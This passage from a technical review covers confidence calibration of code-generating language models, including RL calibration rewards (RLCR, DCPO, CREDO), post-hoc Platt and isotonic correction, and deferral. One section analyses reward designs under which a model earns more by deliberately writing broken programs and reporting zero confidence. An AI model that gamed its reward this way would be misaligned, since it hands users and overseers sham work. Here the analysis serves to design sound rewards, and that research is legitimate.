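For stated confidence, the clearest loss was in discrimination, the ability to separate working programs from failing ones. Averaged over the five benchmarks, AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, although ECE improved from 0.435 to 0.372.

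Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found the opposite with the same model and algorithm, and with training problems from the same collection. On their mathematics tests, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.644 to 0.775 and ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.199. Fan and colleagues had the model list possible errors in its solution before giving a number, while Ma and colleagues asked only for the number. The test sets also differ, but the disagreement is large enough that neither result should count as the general effect of GRPO.

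### Before and after reinforcement learning on code

Both papers also describe training Qwen3-8B on programming problems and testing it before and after. The last two rows show averages over four test sets: LiveCodeBench v5 and v6, HumanEval+, and held-out problems from the training collection.

| Measurement | Pass rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, LiveCodeBench v5 | 23% → 32% | 0.48 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.69 |
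| Ma and colleagues, LiveCodeBench v6 | 20% → 28% | 0.46 → 0.39 | 0.66 → 0.79 |
| Ma and colleagues, HumanEval+ | 90% → 94% | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.80 → 0.82 |
| Fan and colleagues, stated number | 46% → 58% | 0.42 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| Fan and colleagues, number averaged over its possible digits | 46% → 58% | 0.39 → 0.16 | 0.78 → 0.83 |

AUROC rose in every row, and ECE fell clearly in all but one. These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning ruins calibration on code. Ma and colleagues report a higher PCE on all three of their code benchmarks, but PCE has the problem described earlier. On LiveCodeBench v5, PCE after training is 0.52 and ECE is 0.39.

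ECE can fall just because the model solves more problems. On LiveCodeBench v5, the pass rate rose by 9 points and ECE fell by 9. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 71% both before and after. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern on classification tasks, where GRPO reduced ECE mostly by raising accuracy, while confidence stayed close to 1.

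The higher pass rate doesn't fully explain Fan and colleagues' result, because ECE fell by 24 points while the pass rate rose by only 13. By the same reasoning, average stated confidence must have dropped from about 87% to 76%. The reward doesn't explain this drop. The model states its confidence after finishing the program, so the number can't affect whether the program passes, and training doesn't consistently push it up or down. This may be why ECE varied so much across three training runs, with a margin of ±0.07, compared with 0.024 or less for two methods that also reward calibration. The AUROC of the stated confidence rose by 0.06, which is no larger than its margin.

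The change could still be useful to a developer. Among the half of programs with the highest confidence, 57% passed before training and 80% (±8 points) passed afterwards. Much of this gain comes from the higher overall pass rate, since even among the 90% of programs with the highest confidence, the share that passed rose from 44% to 60%.

GRPO on mathematics also helped a little on code. The model that Fan and colleagues trained only on mathematics passed 50% of the programming problems, with an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.32, compared with an ECE of 0.42 for the original model. At least part of the improvement in ECE therefore doesn't depend on training on code.

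#### Entropy during training

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model while GRPO trained it on 6,753 programming problems. After 100 steps, the entropy of its responses had fallen only from 1.05 to 0.92. Entropy also stayed above 0.8 in two larger models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. But when Jin and colleagues made three passes over each batch instead of one and changed a limit on the size of updates, entropy fell to 0.66 and the pass rate reached 17.7%, compared with 15.4% under the standard settings.

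These figures are averages over whole responses of about 5,300 tokens, much of which is reasoning that comes before the program. The program could have become far more predictable without changing the average much.

Jin and colleagues also trained the model with rewards for certainty instead of test results. Entropy fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, and responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer. The model became more certain of both passing and failing programs, and its certainty separated them less well than after GRPO. Training on test results had no comparable effect.

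#### How far the evidence reaches

The direct evidence on code is limited. The code experiments in these three papers used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the programs were short and self-contained. Ma and colleagues don't say which kind of confidence they measured on code. Their largest gain in AUROC, 0.13, was on LiveCodeBench v6, which has only 131 problems in Fan and colleagues' version. With that many problems, each counted once, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.05, and the gain would be only about twice the standard error of the difference.

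The "before" figures describe models that earlier training may already have made overconfident. Qwen3-8B was already a chat model with its own post-training, and Jin and colleagues' smallest model had learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning. Measuring the full effect on code would require starting from a pretrained model and testing it after every stage on the same problems.

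Even less is known about coding agents. Kaddour et al. and Barkan et al. found overconfidence in agents built on finished commercial models, but they had no access to earlier versions of those models, so they couldn't determine whether reinforcement learning caused the overconfidence, reduced it or left it unchanged.

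## Can training reward calibrated confidence in code?

Ordinary RLVR rewards a model when its program passes the tests and ignores any confidence the model states. An obvious remedy is to have the model state its confidence after each program and make the reward depend partly on that number. Most experiments with this idea have used mathematics or question answering, but two papers include experiments on code.

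### A reward for passing and for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with it, then a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For code, z is the test result. The squared term is the Brier score of a single program.

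| Stated confidence | Reward for a pass | Reward for a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a program has probability p of passing, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The stated confidence c affects the average reward only through the penalty (c − p)², which is zero when c equals p, the program's true chance of success. The model therefore earns the most by stating p, and its average reward is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by writing the program most likely to pass. A program with a 70% chance of passing earns up to 0.49 on average, while one with a 40% chance earns at most 0.16, whatever confidence the model states.

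If the tests are weak, the model will learn to predict how often its programs pass them instead of how often they are correct.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Rewarding calibration alone, with R = −(c − z)², gives a model an incentive to write broken programs. Here c is the model's stated confidence, and z is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. A model that deliberately writes a broken program and states a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated and gets a reward of 0, the highest possible. If it instead writes a program with probability p of passing and honestly states c = p, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), or −0.21 when p = 0.7.

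Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. They write f(c) for the reward when the answer is correct and g(c) for the reward when it is wrong. A reward scheme gives the model no reason to fail on purpose or misstate its confidence if and only if it meets three conditions:

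1. At every confidence level, f′(c)/(c − 1) equals g′(c)/c, where the dashes mark slopes. Call the shared value h(c).
2. h(c) is never positive.
3. As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

Under the first two conditions, no stated confidence earns a higher expected reward than the honest one. The expected reward is p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c), and under the first condition its slope is h(c) × (c − p). If h is negative, the reward rises until c reaches p and then falls. If h is zero everywhere, as in ordinary RLVR, honesty doesn't affect the expected reward.

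The third condition ensures that training rewards better programs. When the stated confidence equals the program's chance of passing, p, the expected reward changes with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p). Better programs therefore receive a higher expected reward as long as a pass is rewarded more than a fail at the same confidence. The first two conditions ensure that this difference never shrinks as confidence rises, so checking it at the lowest confidence is enough.

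RLCR has h = −2 everywhere and only just meets the third condition, since a pass and a fail both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier term violates that condition. Honest confidence then earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 0.5, so on hard tasks the model earns more by failing on purpose and reporting zero confidence.

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with different rewards on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. To make some of the questions harder, they removed two paragraphs at random. The model then gave this share of correct answers:

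| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier term alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled term, accuracy fell most sharply on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one mathematics dataset, DeepMath, but did little harm on another, BigMath, so models don't always learn to exploit the loophole.

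Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. One scheme that meets all three, f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. For a program with a 50% chance of passing, stating 0.7 instead of 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.055, while stating 0.3 lowers it by 0.032. This could suit a developer who would rather review too much code than miss a bug. But on DeepMath, accuracy with this reward was 13 to 20 percentage points lower than with the correctness reward. The conditions determine which behaviour has the highest expected reward, but training may not produce that behaviour.

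Tan and colleagues did not test code. Deliberate failure would be at least as easy there, because an empty function is enough.

### What RLCR did to accuracy

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on similar multi-paragraph questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 after RLCR, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). The RLCR model's Brier score was 0.21, which gives a skill score of about 0.1 at a base rate of 62.1%. On mathematics, ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

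The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when it skipped the analysis.

RLCR produced somewhat less accurate code than ordinary GRPO in two studies, Ma et al. and Fan et al., which both trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems. In Ma's tests, the average pass rate over three benchmarks was 48.2% with RLCR and 51.4% with GRPO. The largest gap was on LiveCodeBench v5, where RLCR scored 26.7% and GRPO 32.0%. In Fan's tests, the averages over four test sets were 55.3% and 58.1%. The two studies used different training problems, so a similar loss of about 3 points in both is fairly good evidence that the loss is real. RLCR improved calibration and discrimination in both studies. In Ma's tests, average ECE was 0.19 with RLCR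 and 0.29 with GRPO, and average AUROC was 0.84 and 0.77.

### Separate rewards for the program and the number

Part of the harm may come from giving the whole response a single reward. Suppose a model writes two programs for a task and both pass, but it states a confidence of 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second. RLCR gives them rewards of 0.99 and 0.36. If they are the only two programs in the group, the second gets a negative advantage because of its low stated confidence, so training makes its code less likely even though the code works.

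Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, scores the program and the model's stated confidence separately. The program's reward is 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, while the stated confidence is rewarded for being close to a target. GRPO computes a separate advantage for each part and uses it to change the probabilities of only the tokens in that part.

The target for the confidence number is a weighted average of the program's own result and its group's pass rate. If six of eight programs pass and the weights are equal, the target is 0.875 for a passing program and 0.375 for a failing one. The group's pass rate is a more stable measure of the task's difficulty than a single result, while including the program's own result rewards the model for distinguishing good programs from bad ones.

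DCPO kept its accuracy on code, with an average pass rate of 51.5% in Ma's tests. Its average ECE of 0.17 and AUROC of 0.85 were slightly better than RLCR's. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation in tests on mathematics, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.26.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration when a model is overconfident, because making correct answers more likely also raises average confidence. But the calibration gradient in their derivation leaves out the rise in the pass rate. Suppose a model's passing programs have an average confidence of 0.9 and its failing ones 0.8. If its pass rate rises from 30% to 40%, its average confidence rises only from 0.83 to 0.84. Its overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and pass rate, therefore shrinks from 0.53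 to 0.44 as it learns to solve more tasks.

Another flaw in DCPO's reward is that it uses the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target. Tan and colleagues point out that such a reward isn't a proper scoring rule, so a model may not earn the most by stating its honest confidence. In the group with six passes, a model that can't tell which programs work should state 0.75, but its average penalty is smaller if it states 0.875, which matches the target for three quarters of the programs.

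### A narrow range of starting values

In reinforcement learning of this kind, a model learns only from its own responses. If it never states a confidence of 0.3, it gets no signal that 0.3 would have received a higher reward.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers to each mathematics problem in a training set from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. All three models gave one of a few high confidence values most of the time, even for wrong answers, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

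Rare values also change slowly. For each possible value, the push that training gives to the model's preference for it is

probability of stating the value × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task, but it states a confidence of 0.9 in 99% of its samples and 0.3 in the other 1%. The training push towards 0.3 is about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 25 times larger. At the 1% rate, 92% of groups of eight samples would contain no answer with a stated confidence of 0.3.

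Wang and colleagues found that ECE fell while they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, but AUROC didn't rise and the confidence values stayed concentrated. However, they report an average AUROC of 0.82 across eight mathematics benchmarks after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the original model. Starting with concentrated confidence values seems to limit how much the model learns about ranking its answers, but not to prevent that learning entirely.

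The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The original model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between its own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the success rate for that question. Since 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, CalibSFT draws equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns to state the target for every answer but learns the reasoning only from correct answers, so it isn't trained to repeat its mistakes.

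Starting RLCR from a CalibSFT-trained model lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. CalibSFT also helped four other training methods, including DCPO, but none of these tests used code.

### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

On code, too, models state only a few different confidence values. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the original Qwen3-8B had about 16 usable confidence thresholds, while the versions trained with RLCR and DCPO had 12 and 10. The DCPO version gave its highest confidence value to half of its programs, so a developer couldn't use these values to select only the most confident tenth.

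Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, replaces the sampled number with a probability. They add two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has written its program and an analysis of its uncertainty, CREDO computes

confidence = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)]

CREDO's confidence has the same form as the normalised True or False score described earlier, but CREDO trains it. When confidence is a sampled number, training can only make that number more or less likely, depending on the reward it earned. CREDO's confidence is a smooth function of the model's weights, so the training algorithm can calculate which way to move it and by how much. Fan and colleagues use DCPO's mixed target but square the distance to it, so in the group with six passes, the best answer for a model that can't tell the programs apart is 0.75.

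A bad starting point can still slow learning, because each correction is scaled by c(1 − c), where c is the model's confidence. This factor is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99.

Unlike GRPO, CREDO also gives more weight in training to programs whose result was far from the stated confidence, such as a failure at 0.9 or a pass at 0.2.

#### Results on code

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 9,500 programming problems from the DeepCoder collection. They tested it on 500 other DeepCoder problems, HumanEval+, and LiveCodeBench v5 and v6, sampling four programs per problem. The figures are averages over the four test sets and three training runs, and the margins show how much the runs varied.

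| Training | Pass rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.1% (±0.7) | 0.182 (±0.070) | 0.753 (±0.061) |
| RLCR | 55.3% (±1.3) | 0.075 (±0.005) | 0.815 (±0.014) |
| DCPO | 57.6% (±0.3) | 0.153 (±0.024) | 0.776 (±0.025) |
| CREDO | 60.0% (±1.8) | 0.064 (±0.020) | 0.850 (±0.027) |

CREDO had the best average in every column, but its calibration lead over RLCR was within the variation between runs. Their ECEs differed by no more than 0.005 on three of the four test sets. CREDO's lower average ECE comes from HumanEval+, where its ECE was 0.062 and RLCR's was 0.111. CREDO's clearer advantage is that it achieved this calibration without losing accuracy.

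CREDO's confidence was also better for selecting programs, since 88.5% of the half with the highest confidence passed, compared with 80.9% for RLCR. On DeepCoder and LiveCodeBench, the average pass rates and Brier scores imply skill scores of about 0.46 to 0.48 for CREDO and 0.33 to 0.38 for RLCR. On HumanEval+, where 88% of programs passed, CREDO's skill score was about −0.10, so always predicting the pass rate would have done slightly better.

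Tests with parts of CREDO removed suggest where its gains come from, though each used only one training run. Without the direct training of the confidence score, ECE on code rose from 0.052 to 0.172 and the pass rate barely changed. Without the extra weight on surprising results, the pass rate fell from 61.4% to 57.2% and ECE stayed at about 0.05. The settings used in the main comparison were also the most accurate of those tried on the same test sets. If Fan and colleagues chose them for that reason, the results overstate CREDO's gain in accuracy.

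Because Fan and colleagues pooled programs from different problems, the high AUROCs may also come largely from recognising hard problems.

### Calibration on unfamiliar tasks

A developer's tasks will differ from the training problems, and calibration usually got worse when the tasks changed. Damani and colleagues' question-answering model had an ECE of 0.03 on the kind of question it had trained on, but an average of 0.21 on six other datasets of general knowledge, science and mathematics. Training on correctness alone gave an ECE of 0.46 on those six datasets, and slightly lower accuracy (53.9% against 56.2%). In Wang and colleagues' tests, RLCR's ECE was 0.14 on mathematics and 0.31 on general reasoning. Starting from CalibSFT lowered the ECE on general reasoning to 0.18.

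Fan and colleagues ran the only test of this kind on code. They trained models only on mathematics, then tested them on the four sets of programming problems.

| Training | Pass rate on code | ECE on code, trained on mathematics | ECE on code, trained on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.5% | 0.315 | 0.182 |
| RLCR | 50.2% | 0.228 | 0.075 |
| DCPO | 50.8% | 0.330 | 0.153 |
| CREDO | 50.4% | 0.138 | 0.064 |

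The pass rates of the models trained on mathematics are too close together to explain the differences in ECE. CREDO kept the most calibration, but its ECE was about twice as high as after training on code. On the three harder test sets, its ECE was between 0.15 and 0.18. DCPO was no longer better calibrated than GRPO.

The programming problems were a large change in subject from mathematics, but they were still short, self-contained and easy to check. None of these papers trained a model on such problems and then measured its calibration on functions from real projects or on a coding agent's patches. All the results on code come from one 8-billion-parameter model, so they don't show how much a calibration reward would help a larger one.

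## Can confidence be corrected after training?

Training a model to state its confidence more accurately requires access to its weights and a lot of computing power. A less demanding approach leaves the model unchanged and corrects its scores. A researcher collects programs with known test results, fits a curve that maps raw confidence to the chance of passing, and uses it to convert the scores of new programs. This works with any numerical score, including one from a closed model.

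Methods for correcting confidence after training are older than language models. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared two of them, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, on the classifiers of the time. Early calibration work in software engineering dealt with classifiers that label existing code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Research presented in 2024 at ICSE, a software engineering conference, found that temperature scaling helped calibrate such classifiers on familiar data, but less so on unfamiliar data.

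### Four kinds of curve

Histogram binning sorts the labelled programs into bins by confidence and gives each new program the pass rate of its bin. Isotonic regression also produces a stepped curve, but it fits the positions of the steps to the data. It finds the curve with the smallest squared error among those that never fall as raw confidence rises.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters. Spiess and colleagues first convert the raw confidence c into log-odds, z = ln(c / (1 − c)), and then compute

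corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The slope a sets how much the corrected value changes with the raw one, and b shifts all the values up or down. The usual method is to choose the a and b that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for calibrating neural networks, has only one parameter, a positive number T. For a single confidence value, it is the same as setting a to 1/T and b to zero.

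Suppose we have 30 labelled programs, ten at each of three confidence levels. The last four columns show the corrected values.

| Raw confidence | Passed | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

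Histogram binning copies the dip at 0.7, which may well be noise. Isotonic regression merges the first two groups because their pass rates are in the wrong order. Temperature scaling does badly because it can't move a value across 0.5. Only 40% of these programs pass, and the closest it can get is to assign 0.5 to every program. This is a serious limitation for code, where models are often highly confident on tasks they usually fail. For example, GPT-3.5's mean token probability averaged about 0.79 on single lines from real projects, but only 33% of the lines passed.

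### How many labelled programs a curve needs

Researchers have to test a fitted curve on programs that they didn't use to fit it. Histogram binning, for example, has an expected calibration error (ECE) of exactly zero on its own fitting data, however uninformative the score, because it sets each bin's value to that bin's pass rate. Spiess and colleagues therefore split their programs into five parts, fitted the curve on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The same caution applies to a probe on hidden states. The scikit-learn software library's guide, *Probability calibration*, advises fitting the correction on data that wasn't used to fit the classifier.

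A more flexible correction curve needs more labelled programs. If half the programs in a confidence bin pass, estimating the bin's pass rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 programs, so ten bins need about 1,000, while HumanEval has 164 problems. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) uses Platt scaling because histogram binning and isotonic regression tend to overfit at the usual size of software engineering benchmarks.

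Platt scaling needs less data, but it can still take more than 64 labelled programs to get a positive skill score and a lower ECE. Spiess and colleagues found this by fitting it to random samples of different sizes. Results kept improving as the samples grew into the hundreds of programs.

Rathnasuriya and Yang compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression on the 378 tasks of MBPP+, with about 300 programs available for each fit. They corrected four confidence scores from each of four models, and Platt scaling had the higher skill score in 12 of the 16 cases. Isotonic regression often did slightly worse than always predicting the base rate, which suggests it was fitting noise.

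Simple correction curves can work best even with plenty of data. Guo and colleagues used 872 to 25,000 labelled examples for each correction of their image and text classifiers, and found that temperature scaling usually matched or outperformed the more flexible methods. However, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most on mathematics questions, because it can follow irregular curves that Platt scaling can't.

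### Why a curve can't find the faulty programs

In the running example of 100 programs, 36 of the 60 with a confidence of 0.9 pass, as do 20 of the 40 with a confidence of 0.5. Platt scaling with a = 0.185 and b = 0 can correct these confidences perfectly, because it maps 0.9 to 0.6 and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

| | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.18 | 0.298 | −0.21 | 0.55 |
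| After correction | 0 | 0.244 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

The correction removes the calibration error, but the corrected score is barely more informative than the base rate. Of the 60 programs that had a confidence of 0.9, 36 work and 24 are faulty, and all 60 now have a confidence of 0.6. Any correction curve gives the same output for the same input, so it can't separate the working programs from the faulty ones.

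The order of the groups doesn't change either. A correction curve that always rises keeps the programs in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. *Beyond Confidence* points out that a developer who accepts a fixed share of programs, such as the top 20%, accepts the same ones with or without the correction. Isotonic regression can create ties because its curve has flat steps, but a tie only removes information. Fitting separate curves to different groups of programs can change the order, because two programs with the same raw score can then receive different values.

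A score's ranking therefore limits how much skill any single rising curve can extract from it. To see roughly how, suppose that the scores of passing and failing programs follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart. If r is the base rate, the skill score after a perfect correction is about

r(1 − r)d² / [1 + r(1 − r)d²]

With a base rate of 0.5, this gives:

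| AUROC | Approximate skill score after perfect correction |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.26 |

Skill grows roughly with the square of AUROC's distance from 0.5, so a slightly informative score has almost no skill even when perfectly calibrated. In GPT-3.5's results, Spiess and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between AUROC and skill after rescaling, but little relationship between AUROC and ECE.

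The only way Platt scaling can change the ranking is by reversing it. If failing programs tend to have higher raw scores, the fitted curve slopes downward. CodeGen2's normalised True or False answers on HumanEval had an AUROC of 0.34, yet their skill score after Platt scaling was 0.04, presumably because the curve reversed their ranking.

### What rescaling achieved on generated code

Averaged over all their models, tasks and scores, Spiess and colleagues cut ECE from 0.32 to 0.03 with Platt scaling. Much of this improvement doesn't help identify which programs work. When a score carries no information about which programs pass, the fitted curve is nearly flat, so it gives every program roughly the overall pass rate and ECE falls almost to zero. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse" because all the programs end up in one bin.

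To avoid rewarding uninformative scores for having a low ECE, the study left out the ECE of any rescaled score whose skill was below 0.05. Excluding program length, which served as a baseline, only 18 of 65 combinations of model, task and score met this threshold. Their average ECE was 0.05, higher than the overall average of 0.03, so the uninformative scores looked better calibrated than the useful ones.

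The highest skill score after rescaling was 0.15, up from −1.70, for the product of GPT-3.5's token probabilities on HumanEval. With 164 problems, the standard error is about 0.06, and because this was the best of many results, it is probably somewhat inflated by luck. GPT-3.5's normalised True or False answers reached skill scores of 0.14 on HumanEval and 0.11 on MBPP. The skill score for its stated confidence never exceeded 0.02.

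Rathnasuriya and Yang found much less benefit from correction. Their largest improvement was for CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, where Platt scaling of the mean token probability lowered the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061. Nearly all of the original error came from overconfidence, since CodeLlama passed only 6.6% of these tasks with a mean confidence of about 0.95. The skill score after scaling was about 0.001, because giving every program a confidence of 0.066 would also have produced a Brier score of about 0.061.

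The two best skill scores on BigCodeBench, 0.017 for CodeLlama and 0.016 for Qwen2.5-Coder, came from Platt scaling of the least confident tokens' probabilities. On this benchmark, those probabilities were higher in failing programs than in passing ones, so the fitted curves probably sloped downwards. Isotonic regression, which normally allows only rising curves, had slightly negative skill on the same probabilities. A tool that relies on a downward curve may not work on other benchmarks, since on MBPP+ both models' least confident tokens had higher probabilities in passing programs.

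#### Why the two studies differ

The results look much more alike when we compare similar scores on similar tasks. The Spiess rows use MBPP, and the others use MBPP+, which has stricter tests. For the last four models, AUROC is computed from a basic token-probability score closely related to the mean.

| Study and model | Score | AUROC | Skill before | Skill after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
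| Spiess, GPT-3.5 | Mean token probability | 0.56 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Spiess, CodeGen2 | Mean token probability | 0.52 | −1.80 | 0.00 |
| Spiess, Codex | Mean token probability | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| Spiess, GPT-3.5 | Product of token probabilities | 0.70 | −2.50 | 0.07 |
| Spiess, GPT-3.5 | Normalised True or False | 0.73 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Rathnasuriya, CodeLlama | Mean token probability | 0.57 | −0.85 | 0.001 |
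| Rathnasuriya, DeepSeek-Coder | Mean token probability | 0.56 | −0.34 | 0.001 |
| Rathnasuriya, OpenCoder | Mean token probability | 0.52 | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Rathnasuriya, Qwen2.5-Coder | Mean token probability | 0.62 | −0.21 | 0.01 |

GPT-3.5's mean token probability ranked programs about as weakly as CodeLlama's, and both had almost no skill after rescaling. Most of the difference between the studies comes from scores with an AUROC near 0.7. Rathnasuriya and Yang rescaled only averages of token probability and entropy, taken over the whole program or its least certain tenth. They didn't try the product of token probabilities or a True or False question, and both of these gave Spiess and colleagues some of their best results on functions.

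The product of token probabilities may do better partly because it reflects length. For GPT-3.5, a score based only on the function's length had an AUROC of 0.64 on HumanEval and 0.61 on MBPP, apparently because shorter functions passed more often. Codex is harder to explain, because its mean token probability worked well even though length was no help. Models clearly differ in how well their token probabilities predict whether code works. In Rathnasuriya and Yang's study, Qwen2.5-Coder had the best skill score, 0.041, and also the highest AUROC in its half of the table.

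Neither study gives much reason to expect that generated code can be accepted automatically based on the model's confidence. A skill score of 0.15 is respectable for a forecast, but its error is still 85% of the error from always predicting the base rate.

### Using the curve on a different task

A developer starting on a new kind of task has no labelled programs from it and may want to reuse a curve fitted on another task. Spiess and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5's True or False answers, fitting a curve on either HumanEval or MBPP and applying it to the other. The average skill score fell only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.12, and ECE improved from 0.07 to 0.05. The two benchmarks are similar, though, with short Python functions and pass rates of 65% and 72%.

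A correction curve fitted on single lines from DyPyBench did not work for whole functions. Applied to the product of token probabilities, it gave an average skill score of −1.28 on the function benchmarks, compared with 0.12 for curves fitted on those benchmarks. ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54.

Program length explains a lot of this. When a single line has a product of token probabilities close to zero, the line is unlikely and usually fails. Functions nearly always have products close to zero because they are long, so the curve treats them like unlikely lines. Of the functions, 68% passed, but if the curve was underconfident at every level, its average prediction was about 14%.

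A change in difficulty alone can also make a curve inaccurate. The corrected value of 0.6 in the running example is right only while 60% of the programs with a raw confidence of 0.9 pass. If the developer moves to a harder project where 30% of such programs pass, the corrected confidence is too high by 0.3. She couldn't tell this from the raw scores, because the model still gives these programs 0.9.

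The True or False answers held up better across tasks than the token probabilities did, and Spiess and colleagues suggest they may be more robust in general. One reason could be that the answer always takes the same form, however long the program is.

### Showing the model similar past completions

Examples in the prompt can add information to a confidence score, whereas a curve can only convert the existing score to a different number. Spiess and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 five other completions with their test results, then asked it whether a completed line was correct. They chose the examples either at random or with BM25, a search method that favours texts sharing many words with the query, especially rare ones.

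| Examples in the prompt | Skill score | Skill score after Platt scaling | ECE before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Five at random | −0.29 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Five similar ones (BM25) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Rescaling couldn't make the model's confidence useful when the prompt had no examples or random ones, because the confidence scores didn't reliably rank correct answers above incorrect ones. With similar examples, the skill score rose to 0.15, so those examples must have improved the ranking. This score is based on 1,988 lines and has a standard error of only about 0.02, which makes it much more reliable than the equally high score on HumanEval.

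It's less clear what the model learned from the examples. Lines that share rare words often come from the same project, and projects differ in how reliable their tests are. DyPyBench reports no failing tests in 31 of its 50 projects, so all the failures were in the other 19. Five examples from one project might show that its tests often fail, which would help GPT-3.5 predict the next result without understanding the code. Comparing GPT-3.5's answers with the pass rate of the five retrieved examples would show how much the model contributes.

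For whole functions, retrieving similar examples made little difference after rescaling. The skill score on HumanEval was 0.18 with similar examples and 0.16 with random ones, and on MBPP it was 0.14 with similar examples and 0.16 with random ones. These benchmarks consist of unrelated exercises, so even the most similar past task may have little in common with the new one.

Spiess and colleagues propose that a coding tool could build its own collection of examples by logging each completion with its test results or whether the user accepted it. Acceptance is easier to collect but is a less reliable sign that the code works.

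### Deciding when to defer

A tool that defers shows only some of its programs and passes the rest to a person, a stronger model or further checks. Correcting the scale of its confidence scores helps if the threshold for deferring is based on the costs of errors and reviews. In the first section's example, the developer lost 232 units by trusting the raw scores. The corrected scores of 0.6 and 0.5 are both below her threshold of 0.875, so she would review everything and lose 100 units, the same as with the base rate.

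The corrected score is more useful than the base rate only when the threshold is close to the score's two values. If a review still costs one unit but a missed fault costs 2.25 instead of eight, the threshold is about 0.556. Using the base rate of 0.56, she skips every review and loses 99 units. Using the corrected scores, which have a skill score of 0.01, she skips review only for the 60 programs scored 0.6 and loses 94, a saving of five units.

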